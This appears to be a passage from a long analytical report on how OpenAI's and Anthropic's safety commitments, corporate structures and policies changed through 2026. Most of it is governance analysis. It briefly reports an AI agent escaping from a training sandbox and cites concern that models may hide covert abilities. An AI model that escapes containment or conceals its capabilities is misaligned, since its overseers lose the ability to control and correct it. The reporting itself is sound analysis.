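OpenAI also disclosed in the Charter several things that critics later held against it. It expected to need "substantial resources". It argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to address the technology's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. The Charter does not commit OpenAI to open source, although Murray and Andhov write that it does. OpenAI came closer to such a commitment in its first tax filings, where it said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the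 way".

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for training its models. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, so under that cap it could have received $100 billion before its investment returned anything to the nonprofit.

Even a cap that high had a safety rationale. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that a company with limited returns would have less reason to chase profit "without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous. It presented the Charter's promise to assist a rival as a similar safeguard.

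Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists two employees, three voting board members and about $2.9 million in spending for the nonprofit. The board still had the power to dismiss the chief executive and used it on Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after pressure from Microsoft and a letter from the staff.

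In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company turned into a more conventional for-profit business. That December it proposed that a public benefit corporation run and control the business, while the nonprofit hired staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. The two attorneys general objected to taking control away from the nonprofit, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

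OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose profits are no longer capped. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's share as 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's as roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors own the remaining 47%.

The Foundation holds special shares that let it alone appoint every director of the business, however little of the ordinary stock it owns. News reports have often mistaken its 26% stake for a measure of how much control it has left. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that the nonprofit gave up 74% of its control. Nor did the nonprofit previously have full ownership. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it had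 about 2% of the equity plus the right to all profits above the cap.

It is unclear whether the Foundation gained or lost financially, because OpenAI has not disclosed the full terms of the old profit caps or the size of a warrant that will give the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

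The nonprofit did lose control in other ways. It used to manage the business and now mostly appoints the people who do. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also remove company directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

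OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed, and it had excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. Both arrangements have ended. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Losing these arrangements seems more serious than the nonprofit's smaller share of the equity, because the founders had set up the nonprofit so that AGI would not belong to investors.

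### Conditions set by the attorneys general

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and worked with California Attorney General Rob Bonta. Both agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) list these commitments.

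| Subject | Commitment | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | No explicit extension to other conflicts, such as lobbying |
| Model releases | The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds | Full powers described in an unpublished document |
| Independence | The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board, and a second director joins him within a year | Most directors still on both boards |
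| Charter | The company publishes it and uses its principles | Not part of the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Mission | The Foundation must approve any change and give California 21 days' notice | No veto for the attorney general in the memorandum |
| Reporting | Public reports every year and regular meetings with California officials | Company's own account of its progress |

These commitments are much stronger than what OpenAI first proposed. Not For Private Gain, which had fought the restructuring, still considered the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement. The outcome may even improve on the old structure in one respect, because the attorneys general, who could always supervise the nonprofit, now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them. California can also hire experts, at the Foundation's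 expense, to review major changes.

The safety committee's power to halt a release matters only if its members use it. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is arguably a counterexample, but it was soon reversed, which gives directors little encouragement to try again.

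The Charter is less secure than the mission. California must receive notice before the Foundation agrees to change the mission, but the memorandum's list of changes that require notice does not include changes to the Charter. OpenAI could breach the agreement if it stopped publishing the Charter, but it is less clear what would happen if it kept the Charter online and ignored its promise to assist a rival.

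### The mission statement in the tax filings

American charities have to describe their mission in a public annual tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's wording for every year from 2016 to 2024. Willison points out that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose, so the wording has some legal weight.

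| Tax year | Stated aim | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", and share plans openly | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the promise to share plans | The same | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | The same | Yes |
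| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same, plus "safely" | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | No |

Only two filings, for 2022 and 2023, used the word "safely". The filings before those referred to "safe AI technology" instead. Gioino reports incorrectly that "safely" appeared in every filing before the latest one. The headline's count is also slightly off, because OpenAI changed the statement five times, producing six versions.

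The word "safely" was not in OpenAI's original mission. OpenAI added it in the filing for 2022, the year it released ChatGPT, and removed it two filings later. Still, the filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, is the first with no mention of safety at all. It is also the first without a promise that OpenAI will work free from the need to make money.

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, brought the change to wider attention. He reads it as an explicit signal that OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, now puts profit above the safety of its products. More practically, he worries that boards are hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention it. He blames both OpenAI's board and the attorneys general, and thinks they had better models to follow. When the nonprofit health insurer Health Net became a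 for-profit company in 1992, California regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a foundation. Another model is The Philadelphia Inquirer, a public benefit corporation owned by a nonprofit.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Ebrahim directly. Gioino quotes the company as saying, when it announced its restructuring, that it had "rephrased" its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity," it wrote. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the company's chair, Taylor (2025), likewise described OpenAI as a nonprofit still dedicated to its founding mission.

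The best evidence for OpenAI's side is its 2018 Charter, which contains almost word for word the mission statement in the 2024 filing. OpenAI had used that statement publicly for years while giving a different one in its tax returns. It could plausibly have been correcting that inconsistency, and it would be odd to accuse it of inventing a mission in 2025 that left out safety.

But in the Charter the sentence introduced several paragraphs about safety, while in the tax filing it stands alone. OpenAI could easily have kept a few words about safety in the filing, which regulators read, during a year when two attorneys general were questioning its commitment to safety.

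Ebrahim probably overstates the legal effect of the new wording in OpenAI's tax return. The attorneys general tied OpenAI to the mission in its certificate of incorporation, not to the summary in the tax return. Jennings's office describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The attorneys general also required the company's directors to decide safety questions by the mission alone. So the new wording reflects what OpenAI chose to emphasise, but it did not free the boards from responsibility for safety.

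### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left the board in 2018. In August 2024 he filed the case that later went to trial. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to send up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and unwind the for-profit business.

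The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations were unconditional, that he had supported a for-profit arm himself, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of his company, xAI.

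Emails that became public through the dispute show that the founders had mixed motives from the start. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that Musk in particular was obsessed with the idea of Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, dominating the technology. In January 2016, weeks after the founding announcement, Sutskever told the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

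By 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts. They fell out over who would run it. That September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms could leave him with absolute control over AGI. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, a question outsiders would also ask years later.

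Molo also obtained a journal Brockman kept in those years. In one entry, Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. On the stand, he acknowledged that he had agreed with OpenAI's original promise to work for humanity without needing to make money, and that his stake in the business might now be worth more than $20 billion.

This looks very bad for Brockman, but it is weaker evidence about the mission than it seems. The entry was at least partly about treating Musk fairly, and a founder could cheat a colleague and still care about safe AI. It also suggests that Brockman had moral qualms about the nonprofit, which he would be unlikely to record in a private journal if he had only ever wanted the money. The size of his stake in 2026 is little evidence of what he wanted in 2015, when nobody could have expected it. But the stake gives him a strong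 reason to believe today that the restructuring was right.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide any of this. A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years, so the jurors had to decide whether Musk knew of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI said he did, because he had stopped donating in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case.

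OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the verdict was substantive, not technical. He was right that the jurors had rejected Musk's account of when he learned what was happening, but they never considered whether OpenAI had breached a trust, or whether one existed. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, in 2019 or at any other time.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026), and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and suggested that an appeal court would be reluctant to overturn it because it concerned a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even if Musk won, the appeal would probably concern only the time limit. Murray and Andhov conclude from the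 case that relying on private individuals is a poor way to enforce a nonprofit's duties. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general, who had settled for their conditions seven months before the verdict.

### New principles and a proposed limit on superintelligence

On 26 April 2026, just before the trial, Altman (2026) published five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival. However, OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in June, and its agreement with California requires the company to publish it. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

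Altman replaced a fairly definite promise with a vaguer expectation. He wrote that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also said OpenAI would be open about when and why its principles changed, but he did not explain in the post how the new principles relate to the Charter.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a more ambitious proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A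 laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman thought the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

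They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. Their proposal also depends on other companies in a way that the Charter did not. In 2018 OpenAI said it would drop out of a dangerous race and help the leader. In 2026 it argued that laboratories need shared rules so that the cautious ones are not left behind. That argument is reasonable, but it lets OpenAI carry on at full speed until its competitors agree.

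OpenAI can cite one safety measure that it says it took alone and "at a real competitive cost". In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training. If the pause set OpenAI back as much as the company says, it is better evidence of concern for safety than any mission statement. However, OpenAI was reacting to an incident, and the Charter was supposed to prevent the competitive pressure that makes pausing a disadvantage.

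### Drift, the same goal or doubtful motives

Mission drift describes much of this history well. In 2019, OpenAI needed more money than donors would give it, and later more than investors would provide under a profit cap. Somebody committed to safe AGI could accept the reason for each step. Together, the steps turned a laboratory that promised not to need financial returns into a company preparing to list its shares. Not For Private Gain describes the result as commercial goals being "elevated from means to end".

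Drift explains OpenAI's conduct less well after 2023. OpenAI's December 2024 plan was a deliberate decision to take the business out of the nonprofit's control, and the company gave it up only after the attorneys general intervened. Leaders who had merely drifted might have been expected to correct course when someone pointed out how far they had gone. OpenAI's leaders instead planned to make the new course permanent, though they may have believed that the mission required it.

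OpenAI says that only its words and approach have changed, which is hard to refute because its goal of benefiting humanity is so broad. Almost any useful product benefits humanity somehow, and Altman now presents even the company's enormous purchases of computing power as a consequence of its belief in universal prosperity. Changes to the safeguards that OpenAI once considered necessary to reach the goal are more informative. The company has removed the profit cap and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The mission used to come before profit in every decision, but now it clearly does so only in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI has not shown that the dangers these safeguards were meant to prevent have become smaller.

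The evidence for doubting the founders' motives is weaker. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions for shareholders, and that same year he and the other founders were planning a for-profit arm. The plan did not quite contradict the statement, since a nonprofit could control such an arm and cap its profits, as happened in 2019. But a donor or new employee who heard only the public statement would have thought the founders were far more settled on the nonprofit form than they were.

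## Anthropic and the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competing laboratory in 2021. They argued that a safety-focused company building the most capable models would do more good than one that stayed away. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. That year it also fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models, circulated an AI bill that safety advocates considered weak, and called for the industry to slow down.

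### Why the founders built frontier AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that he wondered early on whether to work in AI. He decided that the danger depended on how developers trained, tested and restrained their models. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company could therefore make the whole industry safer, because other companies could copy the safety techniques it published and would have to match its practices to compete for staff. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

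When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The best public example is the RSP. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because governments were also asking for such policies.

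Amodei admits that a company in the lead can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, the founders' argument supports building good models more strongly than building the best ones.

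### Directors chosen by a trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors of such a company have to weigh its purpose against profit, and shareholders normally choose them. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

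Ben & Jerry's independent directors had authority over the social mission but not over the business. Anthropic's trustees can choose directors who have authority over both, although shareholders might lawfully take that power away. Critics also doubt that the trustees have used this power well. The trustees chose Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as a director, and critics found little sign that he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

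### What the founders said about the frontier

In its published statements, Anthropic is cautious about the frontier of AI capabilities but does not promise to stay behind it. In 2023 the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in spring 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. It released Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

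People who spoke to the company privately remember something firmer. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen got the impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Ruben Bloom, who has worked on the forum LessWrong, says employees told him that year that the company "commits to not push the frontier". In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said pushed the frontier. Some employees have since said that holding back was a general aim at the time, not a commitment.

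Anthropic probably did give the impression that it would not push the frontier, and benefited from it, even if nobody made a formal promise. People's recollections of what Amodei said in private agree with each other, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has conceded that such talk helped recruit people who cared about safety. The recollections can't establish exactly what Amodei said, and people who wanted reassurance may have heard more than he meant. Mowshowitz complains that the company must have known what people believed and did nothing to correct them.

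### The 2023 policy and its pause clause

The RSP, published on 19 September 2023, was much easier to check, because Anthropic wrote it as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic didn't yet know what later models would require.

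Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready in time. It also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to.

From its first version in 2023, the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made this exception much broader. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own, provided it admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that this made all of the commitments conditional in principle.

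Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. In its notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. It extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one. That May, about a week before it first released a model under ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the dangers ASL-3 addressed did not depend much on employees stealing a model, but the timing made it look as though the company was adjusting the standard to what it could meet.

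Still, Anthropic put ASL-3 in place in May 2025. This involved building classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The policy had forced the company to do difficult work before a release, as intended.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that wording. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

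| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Conditional |
| Help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | The same or stronger | Unconditional |
| Security against theft by states | Part of ASL-4 | Recommendation for the industry, plus ambitious security research at Anthropic | Conditional |
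| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such case; a higher threshold for AI research | Recommendation for the industry |
| Future safeguards | Safety levels specified in advance | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Public, nonbinding goals |
| Overall risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models | New requirement |
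| External review | Input from outside experts | Public review of some Risk Reports | Required in narrow circumstances |
| A competitor's better safeguard | No promise to match it | "Significant effort" to match it if the cost is comparable | New, without a promise to delay |

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic needs to catch up with their standards.

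Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Yet Anthropic says it is preparing for this situation, and it is the one in which a company would be most tempted to cut corners. The promise about having a lead may also seldom apply, since American frontier companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart.

Instead of the general pause, the policy now requires a Risk Report that describes the dangers remaining after safeguards and explains why the benefits justify them. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its competitors would pose the same danger anyway, it must compare itself with those competitors in the report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic could therefore report that the risk is unacceptably high across the industry and release its model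 anyway, though this would at least make the danger public.

External reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. But Anthropic is required to use them only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions, though it can also volunteer for review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. In October, the evaluation group METR published a review of the report's section on misalignment.

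### Anthropic's three reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite.

The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe. But passing those tests didn't prove that the models were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it was hard to make that case without being sure that a threshold had been crossed.

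The political climate had also moved against regulation. Governments were more interested in competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

Finally, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that SL5, the level of security needed against the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

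The first reason explains why the thresholds didn't persuade other people, but not why Anthropic had to give up its own promise to pause, since it took precautions in 2025 even when it was unsure. The RAND finding doesn't quite fit the change either, because version 3.0 moved SL4 to the industry recommendations, and SL4 is less demanding than SL5. Meeting SL4 may still be too expensive for one company, but that doesn't make it impossible.

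Williams and Freund also report a fourth argument, which may be better than the other three. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Without that penalty, the company can be more honest about risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made the competitive argument more bluntly, telling Time magazine that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

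### The argument over broken promises

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have left it behind its competitors. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could drop the commitment and say why, which they think was the best of the three. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

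Even so, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. A pause would have sent a credible signal that could have pushed governments to act, while a Risk Report will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse. And they say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", since it sets its goals, judges its progress and mostly decides what to redact.

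They also suggest some modest commitments that Anthropic could have made, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. These suggestions are awkward for Anthropic because it didn't need its rivals' cooperation to adopt them, so its argument about competitors doesn't excuse leaving them out.

Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to announce the change than to break the policy quietly later, but he says the change broke a promise that people had relied on. His best evidence is what Anthropic employees said before 2026. When someone complained online that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong,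 says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast, like Ulysses with the Sirens.

Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic could never move them. Thomas thinks critics have taken that exchange out of context, but he agrees that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they were. He says this showed poor judgement, including his own. He adds that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

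An admission like this from inside the company is strong evidence that outsiders had not simply misread the policy. It doesn't show that anyone lied. Employees may have believed what they told Habryka. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, joined after Anthropic made the original commitments and had long described them as weaker than other employees did. But a commitment is supposed to hold even when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should say it is "intending" to do things, not that it has "committed" to them.

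Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, and that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should face consequences for having published it. In his view, a company that stopped only because it had promised to would look as though it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

Another critic, I.M.J. McInnis, objected to Anthropic blaming the political climate. Amodei had opened many of his essays by dismissing a pause, and McInnis argued that a leading developer helps shape the public support it then says is missing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that if companies across the industry had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, "the race dynamic might not have ...", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

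### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; explicit freedom to pause when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Trust's power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers; regular briefings for the trust |
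| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules on updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; disclosure of redactions; fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Version 3.2 strengthened oversight. The trust can now demand an external review even when the policy's narrow conditions for one aren't met, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

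The changes to the threshold for automated research matter because the promises to delay and the automatic requirement for external review depend on it. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI probably helped to double the pace of progress. For example, if developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Fitting two such years of progress into one would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

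In version 3.4 Anthropic added that it would not count a steady or slowing pace of progress as acceleration, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that if other causes keep slowing progress, the help from AI may only offset them and never produce a runaway acceleration. But the change means that models could do a great deal of Anthropic's research, short of replacing its researchers entirely, without triggering the strictest parts of the policy. The repeated revisions support Anthropic's claim that thresholds are hard to define, but they also show how much its remaining commitments depend on definitions it can rewrite.

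In November 2026, just before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

Anthropic has met some of its nonbinding goals. It promised to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the method had to work at least as well as the efforts of all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, nearly three months early. This is an achievement if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and declared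 the result. It also had "moderate confidence" that it could reach the goal when it set it, so meeting it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a goal threatened a product.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already doing business with the US military when it changed its policy. It won a Defense Department contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for the government's classified networks, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The company would not let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

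After the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions in early 2026 and Anthropic would not drop them, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep unsafe suppliers out of military contracts. Anthropic went to court. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

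This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. They could have given way and kept a valuable customer, but they opposed a government that could seriously damage the company, over uses that no law required them to refuse.

The Fudan analysis is more sceptical, calling the company's emphasis on safety a "carefully constructed protective layer" around its close ties with the military. The restrictions were narrow, covering only Americans and only fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also benefited from its refusal, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days (Axios, cited in Atlas Daily). But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused, and a surge in downloads doesn't make up for being labelled a threat to national security.

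The dispute is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would stop building a dangerous model, because a company can refuse a customer and keep competing but might fall behind if it paused for long. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for its stand and said he had more hope for a laboratory that refuses something now than for one that promises to refuse it later.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill legislators were already considering. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

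Critics had seen something similar in 2024, when Anthropic asked California legislators to change SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, so that the attorney general could sue a company only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Anthropic later wrote a mildly favourable letter about the amended bill but never formally supported it. Requiring proof of imminent danger suits developers, because they hold most of the evidence. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0. If the company often can't tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the government would struggle to prove to a judge that it had.

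Anthropic could reply that it was circulating a draft, and that a modest law which passes does more good than a strict one that fails. It said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later Amodei publicly took a stronger position, writing that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with such a law should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic, strongly agreed on both points. Outsiders were able to object to the draft bill only because somebody leaked it. The leak may have changed Anthropic's position, or the draft may have expressed it badly.

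### Amodei's calls to slow down

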